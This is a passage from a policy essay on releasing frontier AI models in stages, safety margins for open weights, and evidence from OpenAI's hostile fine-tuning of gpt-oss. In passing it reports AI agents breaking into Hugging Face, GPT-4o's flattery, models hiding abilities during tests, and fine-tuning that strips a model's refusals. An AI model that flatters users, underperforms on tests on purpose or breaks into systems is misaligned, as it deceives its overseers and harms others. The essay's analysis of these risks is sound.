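1. internal use by its own staff
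2. restricted access for outside testers and selected customers
3. a public service that keeps the weights private
4. open weights.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a serious fault, and that each of the first three levels has a 50 per cent chance of revealing it. If nobody finds a fault at any of them, the chance that the model has one falls to about 1.4 per cent. A developer that goes straight to open weights takes the full 10 per cent risk.

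Developers have found faults at different stages. OpenAI caught the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra in internal testing, but recognised GPT-4o's flattery only after the public had started using the update.

The calculation assumes that each level could reveal the fault. A public service with good filters may not reveal it, so the developer should also give some trusted testers a version without the safeguards. Each level also has to last long enough for delayed harm to show.

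The early levels also carry risks. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before OpenAI had released the model mainly responsible, so internal use is a safe first step only if the systems around the model are secure. A public service lets competitors collect the model's answers for distillation, so withdrawing the service doesn't fully undo the step. The order of the levels matters most for a model well ahead of anything already published.

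### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

A developer has reasons to move faster than these rules allow, since it may gain more than everyone else if the technology turns out well and bear less of the harm if it doesn't. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study how a regulator should deal with such a developer when the technology is irreversible. In their model, the developer can raise the level of the technology but never lower it.

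People learn about the technology by scaling it up and by waiting. Scaling up may reveal a danger only after it is too late to go back, while waiting delays the benefits. The company learns at least as much as the regulator in both ways.

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend what they call an adaptive speed limit, a maximum level that the regulator revises as evidence comes in. The company pays nothing below the limit and may not exceed it. The regulator sets the limit at the level it would choose itself, using only what it knows. For example, it might allow level 3 this year and level 4 next year if level 3 has gone well. If the evidence is bad, it keeps the limit at 3.

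Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy has a better worst-case result, across everything the company might learn and every difference between its interests and the public's that the model allows. The main reason is that the company is more eager to scale up than the public would want. If even such a company stays below the limit, it probably has private information that makes waiting worthwhile, and the public benefits from the wait too, so the regulator doesn't need to push it up to the limit. They also show that, if the number of possible levels is finite, this is the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator will never have reason to abandon.

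The limit combines well with the other rules. A regulator could base the height of each increase on the warning zone or the safety surplus, and the time between increases on the delay of harm. But the proof assumes that the regulator can measure the level and enforce the limit, and that there is only one company. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limit and how to monitor it. In June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they also thought that developers might still be some distance from needing a limit, because more powerful AI had not caused significant harm.

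### Danger per month and danger per step

Slowing down doesn't reduce every kind of danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state hazard and step hazard. State hazard comes from an existing model and builds up every month the model remains available. Step hazard comes from moving to a more capable model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far the developer moves, however long the move takes.

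In Gan's model, the hazard in any month is

[h + k × v] × e^(−S).

Here h is the state hazard per month, k is the step hazard per unit of capability, v is the number of units gained that month, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. If a developer halves v, it halves the step hazard per month but takes twice as many months to gain the same capability.

Suppose a developer wants to gain 10 units, with a step hazard of 0.01 per unit and a state hazard of 0.005 per month. Over 10 months, the total hazard is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15, which corresponds to a 14 per cent chance of catastrophe. Taking 20 months instead raises the total to 0.20 and the chance to 18 per cent. But if researchers use the extra time to halve both hazards throughout, the 20-month total falls to 0.10 and the chance to 9.5 per cent.

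A monthly limit on risk needs a limit on total risk as well, because a developer can meet the monthly limit by spreading the same dangerous steps over more time. Publishing a model makes the problem worse, because its state hazard continues even while the developer pauses, whereas a developer can end the state hazard of a private model by switching it off.

Gan works through a scenario based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The scenario runs from an AI that can fully automate software engineering to one that beats the best human experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed this takes 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance that humans irreversibly lose control. If the leading developer halted, a rival would need about a year to catch up.

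Under the plan that Gan calls learn-then-replay, the developer uses all its computing power for safety research for the first 12 months. It then develops its models at the original pace, a year late. Because its computing power has quadrupled by then, model development takes 12.5 per cent of the total instead of 50 per cent, and safety research gets the rest. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8 per cent, even if safety research is only 69 per cent as productive as in the main scenario. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years' services, including everything in the first two years.

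Gan acknowledges that these numbers are calculated from other people's guesses. Some forecasters put the danger far below 75 per cent, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces it. If that research were less than 57 per cent as productive as in the main estimate, no plan could meet both Gan's monthly risk limit and the one-year deadline. If it achieved nothing, one policy that slows development by a year would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. The benefit of a slower schedule therefore depends on the work people do in the extra time.

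### Rivals and accumulated computing power

Competition makes the waiting rule the hardest to follow. In the earlier example, bringing the legacy down to 1 per cent took more than 14 quiet months. That is longer than the year a rival would need in Gan's scenario, and longer than open models usually take to match the best closed ones. If only one developer waited that long, another would probably take the step first.

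Competitors can also undermine the size limits while obeying them. Suppose one developer publishes a model at level 3, another replies with level 4, and the first follows with level 5. Each has moved only one unit beyond what was already open, but if this happens within a few weeks, nobody has had time to see the warning signs at level 3. Limits on size and timing should therefore be measured from the most capable model anyone has published. This requires an agreement or a regulator, and neither will restrain developers outside its reach.

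The objection is weaker against the other precautions. Testing a model internally and with selected outsiders may take only weeks, and a developer that keeps its weights private can still sell access. Competition gives a developer a reason to accept more risk, but it doesn't make a large step safer.

Another possible drawback of pauses is that computing power may accumulate while developers wait. In Gan's scenario, a year's pause leaves a developer with four times as much computing power, enough to double the speed of its research. The AI Futures Project worries that unused computing power could lead to very rapid progress once an international agreement ended.

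Gan finds that an early pause can reduce the danger even if nobody learns anything from it, because the developer waits while its model is still fairly safe and then spends less time at each of the more dangerous levels. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 4.7 percentage points, while one that starts after about month 13 raises it. The result assumes that going twice as fast only doubles the step hazard per month, and that the danger ends when the period does. Neither assumption fits published models very well. Hurrying leaves less time to notice warnings between releases, and nobody can withdraw a published model when the period ends, so reaching the most dangerous level sooner means being exposed to it for longer.

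A pause before a permanent step should therefore come with a limit on the size of the next step. Otherwise a developer could pause for a year, then catch up in a single large training run and skip the levels at which people might have seen a warning. An adaptive speed limit would prevent this if the regulator could enforce it, because it caps the level at each date however much computing power the developer has saved up. The developer could use its spare chips for safety research or to serve customers, though the more spare chips it had, the more tempted it would be to break the limit.

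## How much safety margin a permanent step needs

Developers also have to set a safety margin, which is how far below the estimated threshold the estimated level should be after a step. If a developer can withdraw a model, the margin has to allow for what might go wrong before it does so. Published weights can't be withdrawn, so the margin for publishing them has to allow for everything people may do with the copies for as long as they are useful, which could be years.

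### Working out the margin

For a recoverable step, two things can use up the margin. The developer may have underestimated the model, and the model may become more dangerous while staff are still noticing the problem and withdrawing it. If e is the error in the estimate, g is the rate at which users can increase the model's abilities, and t is the time until withdrawal, the margin has to be at least

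e + g × t.

After a permanent step, the copy's useful life, T, takes the place of t. Defences may also improve in that time. If hospitals protect their networks better, for example, it takes a more capable model to do serious harm, so the threshold rises. If it rises at a rate d, the margin becomes

e + (g − d) × T.

Suppose the developer measures capability in doublings, where one doubling might mean that a model can complete tasks twice as long. The error is 1 doubling, and users gain 1 doubling a year.

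| Step | Calculation | Margin in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Private model, withdrawn after a month | 1 + 1/12 | 1.1 |
| Published model with a three-year life | 1 + 3 | 4 |
| The same, if defences gain half a doubling a year | 1 + 3 − 1.5 | 2.5 |

With a margin of 1.1 doublings, the developer can reach just under half the estimated threshold, and with a margin of 4 doublings it can reach only a sixteenth. If the threshold is 5 doublings above the best model already open, the developer could offer a private service 3.9 doublings above that model. It could publish a model only 1 doubling above it, or 2.5 doublings if defences improve.

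Mistakes about the rate of improvement also matter more when a step is permanent. If users might gain anywhere from half a doubling to 2 doublings a year, the private model needs a safety margin of 1.04 to 1.17, while the published model needs 2.5 to 7 if defences don't improve.

If the rates change over time, the margin has to cover the worst moment in the copy's life. Suppose defenders make no progress for two years and then gain all 1.5 doublings in the third. The developer would need a margin of 3 at the end of the second year, even though 2.5 would be enough at the end of the third.

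### Tests that understate a model

A test can understate a model's ability because the model refuses to answer. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. The model scored about zero on a set of long questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them, while human experts scored roughly 20 per cent. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that a copy beat the experts after OpenAI trained it to comply and to do better at biology.

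Developers can also miss abilities that a model would show with a little more help. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite work in which a few training examples and more reasoning raised a model's results well above those advertised. They say researchers do not yet understand these hidden abilities well in open models. Test results are also noisy, with a margin of statistical error of several percentage points on some of OpenAI's tests.

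Anthropic (2023) acknowledged in the first edition of its Responsible Scaling Policy that nobody could put a true upper limit on what a generative model can do, and expected that a much more capable model might hide its abilities during some tests. A developer can shrink e by testing more thoroughly, but nobody has measured how large it usually is, and it may well grow as models improve.

### Improvement after release

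In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed techniques that improve a model after its main training, such as teaching it to use a web browser. They estimated that most of these raised test scores as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some as much as a twentyfold increase. Those are about 2.3 and 4.3 doublings of training compute, though not necessarily of capability. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. The gains apply only to the tasks each technique suits and can't be added together, but they show that a model's abilities at publication are a poor guide to what it will be able to do once users have modified it.

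Cheaper computing lets more people run the same model and run it more often. According to *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), the chips needed to run Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at its original precision cost at least 300,000 dollars. Storing each weight in one byte instead of two reduced that to about 200,000. Repeated attempts also become affordable. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per problem to solve three quarters of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. An attacker working on a live system might get caught long before then, but one searching published code for flaws could keep trying.

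Developers have tried to make models harder to retrain for harmful purposes. According to Casper and colleagues, the most resistant models withstood only several hundred steps of such training in independent tests. Even a model that withstood thousands of steps might delay an attacker by only minutes and cost them tens of dollars.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to measure some of this improvement. Its researchers acted as an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain the model but could not build an equally good one from scratch. They trained one copy to stop refusing requests and two others to be as capable as possible, one in biology and one in hacking. They then compared these copies with o3, a leading closed model from OpenAI, and with open models from three Chinese developers.

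In biology, the retrained copy beat o3 by one point on one of the four in-house tests and did worse on the others. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a web browser.

Retraining made little difference to gpt-oss's hacking ability. No version of gpt-oss did better than o3, and no model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The researchers tried several other ways to raise gpt-oss's scores, but none added more than four percentage points.

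OpenAI rates a model's capability in biology as "High" if the model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology or hacking even after this training, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

Worst-case tests like this give much better evidence than tests of the released version alone, and AISI considers them a crucial step before an open release. But as of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open model whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release.

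Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have found the model's full ability. Their training sets were fairly small, their tools were basic, and they did not restore the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also tested a near-final checkpoint, which they believed had similar abilities to the published model. In terms of the formula, the study reduced e and measured some of the improvement possible with 2025 methods, but it could not measure what people would do with the methods available in 2027.

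### Margins in company frameworks

To leave a safety margin, Anthropic aimed in its 2023 policy to have its tests for dangerous abilities trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger. Effective compute, its measure of progress, is roughly the amount of computing that would have produced an equally capable model without any improvement in training methods. The company promised to run the tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools.

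Much of that buffer covered the gap between tests. In the worst case, a model would fall just short of triggering one test and have four times the effective compute by the next, leaving it a factor of 1.5, or about 0.6 doublings, below the level of concern. A published model that gained one doubling a year on the same scale would use up that margin in seven months, even if the original estimate contained no error.

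The policy also allowed for some improvement after training. A model counted as dangerous if it could reach the relevant level with extra work costing less than 1 per cent of its training cost, using the best techniques Anthropic knew of at the time. This test left out techniques that nobody had yet invented. Anthropic saw a small risk that these might enable a stolen model to survive and spread by itself, and noted that such improvements were hard to estimate.

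Anthropic has since moved from fixed numbers towards safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system meets a stated safety standard. In October 2024 it replaced its predetermined tests with a requirement to show that a model was far enough from each threshold. It kept the fourfold interval but lengthened the three-month interval to six months.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) kept capability thresholds and the company's existing ASL-3 protections. The main text sets no fixed testing interval measured in effective compute and no numerical buffer. Instead, Anthropic promised to publish reports on its models' risks every three to six months and called on all leading developers to make strong arguments that their models were safe.

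Version 3.0 also weakened Anthropic's promise to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company had originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. In the new version, it promised to delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it had a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace of development. By July 2026, Anthropic had revised the policy several more times, to version 3.4.

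OpenAI has relied on precaution instead of a numerical buffer. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as having High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help novices enough to reach that level. This precaution makes some allowance for error in the tests but no special allowance for years of later improvement, which matters less for a product that OpenAI can change or withdraw.

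OpenAI released gpt-oss less than a month later. It had judged o3 to be below High, and the retrained gpt-oss did no better than o3 overall. But the study did not estimate how far below High either model was, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the margin would cover three years of improvement.

Neither company set a larger numerical margin for open release in these documents. In 2023 Anthropic required experts to try to misuse a dangerous model through every kind of access it offered, including published weights. It thought that passing this test with released weights might be "difficult or impossible". Version 3.0 also asks developers to show that theft of the weights would not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. A company can meet that standard by preventing theft, but one that publishes the weights would have to show that the model is safe in an attacker's hands.

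The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* notes that the industry has no common standard for open release. It proposes tiers that let developers release a model more openly if they have shown more convincingly that it is safe. One way to put this into practice would be to require a larger safety margin for each more open tier.

### Does an unlimited life need an unlimited margin?

Copies of a published model can last indefinitely, but that alone does not make the required margin infinite. The formula does give an infinite margin if users' gains outpace defences forever, and in that case the developer should keep the weights private.

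But the gains may slow down. Suppose users gain 1 doubling in the first year and half the previous year's gain in each year after that. Their total gain never exceeds 2 doublings, so a margin of 3 is enough even if defences never improve. If defences improve by half a doubling every year, they match users' yearly gain in the second year and exceed it from the third, so a margin of 1.5 is enough.

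The hacking results for gpt-oss give some support to the idea that gains slow down. Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that specialised training added so little, because OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to act as an agent. But a new technique could make old models much better, and defences can weaken if people stop maintaining them.

A copy of a model also stops being useful to attackers before the file is gone. The attacker in OpenAI's study needed gpt-oss because they couldn't train an equally good model themselves. Once they can, or once someone publishes a better model, the old copy gives them little they couldn't get elsewhere. Stronger open models appeared within a year. This limits how much later harm anyone can blame on the release of gpt-oss, but the public is no safer if attackers have moved on to a better model.

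### The reply from marginal risk

Supporters of open release often argue that a developer should consider only the danger a model adds to what is already available, which researchers call the marginal risk. If an equally capable model is already open, people can improve that one in the same ways, so a second adds little risk even though its release is permanent. A developer in this position may not need the full safety margin.

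OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases because it could not effectively intervene after publication. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored as well as gpt-oss, or nearly so. Wallace and colleagues retrained only their own model, so they probably underestimated the other models and overestimated what gpt-oss added. They also pointed out that test scores leave out differences that could matter to an attacker, such as how easy a model is to retrain.

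The main weakness of the argument is that many small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose the estimated threshold is at level 10, the best open model is at level 6, and developers then publish a series of models, each 0.3 doublings better than the last. None adds much, but the fourteenth is past the threshold. Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves and recommend that developers consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

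A fixed ceiling would prevent the gradual climb. With a margin of 2.5, the ceiling in this example is level 7.5, so developers could publish five of these models but not the sixth, even though it would add no more than each of the others. Such a ceiling matters more for open weights because developers cannot withdraw earlier models to lower the standard of comparison again, so it can only rise.

In 2023 Anthropic accepted that better defences might make a model less dangerous, but refused to count other companies' language models as part of the existing risk. It feared a "race to the bottom" in which each company used the others' dangerous models to excuse its own. Version 3.0 permits arguments from marginal risk but adds conditions. If the risk from the whole industry is high and such an argument is a major reason for going ahead, Anthropic's board and the trust that helps oversee the company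 must both approve the report. Anthropic must also describe how its models and protections compare with its competitors', and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

These conditions make the reasoning easier to criticise, but they don't limit the total risk. If one developer ignores a ceiling, others can fairly cite marginal risk to justify publishing a similar model, but it is a weak justification for going further.

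### The reply from adaptation buffers

Society can also prepare for an ability before it becomes widely available. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an ability that has already spread to a given extent. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between an ability's appearance in the leading models and its wide availability. She suggests using this time to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, prepare to produce vaccines quickly and help operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their networks.

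Toner thinks that trying to stop dangerous abilities from ever spreading would be both ineffective and oppressive. Models that run on consumer chips soon gain the same abilities, so governments would have to monitor more and more people to prevent access. But she favours temporary restrictions, because they lengthen the buffer. Better forecasts also lengthen it, by letting defenders start preparing before the ability arrives.

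If defences gain d doublings a year during a buffer of B years before release, the margin needed falls by d × B. At the earlier rate of half a doubling a year, a six-month buffer reduces it from 2.5 to 2.25, and a two-year buffer reduces it to 1.5. If defenders could gain a full doubling in six months, a six-month buffer would reduce it to 1.5. Researchers have measured a lag of close to six months between closed and open models in hacking, so the benefit depends heavily on how fast defenders can work. Nobody has measured that speed, but it is probably higher for a browser that updates itself than for hospital equipment that engineers have to replace.

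A developer should be cautious about reducing the safety margin because it expects better defences in the future. A repair that most users have already installed is much better evidence for a smaller margin than a government's plan to fund a repair. The developer also has to count the defences that the people at risk have, since they may not have access to the best models or the staff to use them.

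Toner does not claim that adaptation will always succeed. Very rapid progress could bring several dangers at once, and a new technique could suddenly make published models much better at hacking, which would use up their safety margin after release. She also limits the argument to misuse. Societies have long experience of adapting when new technology makes criminals more powerful, but they have no experience of controlling machines more capable than people, and she is much less hopeful that adaptation would work against such machines.
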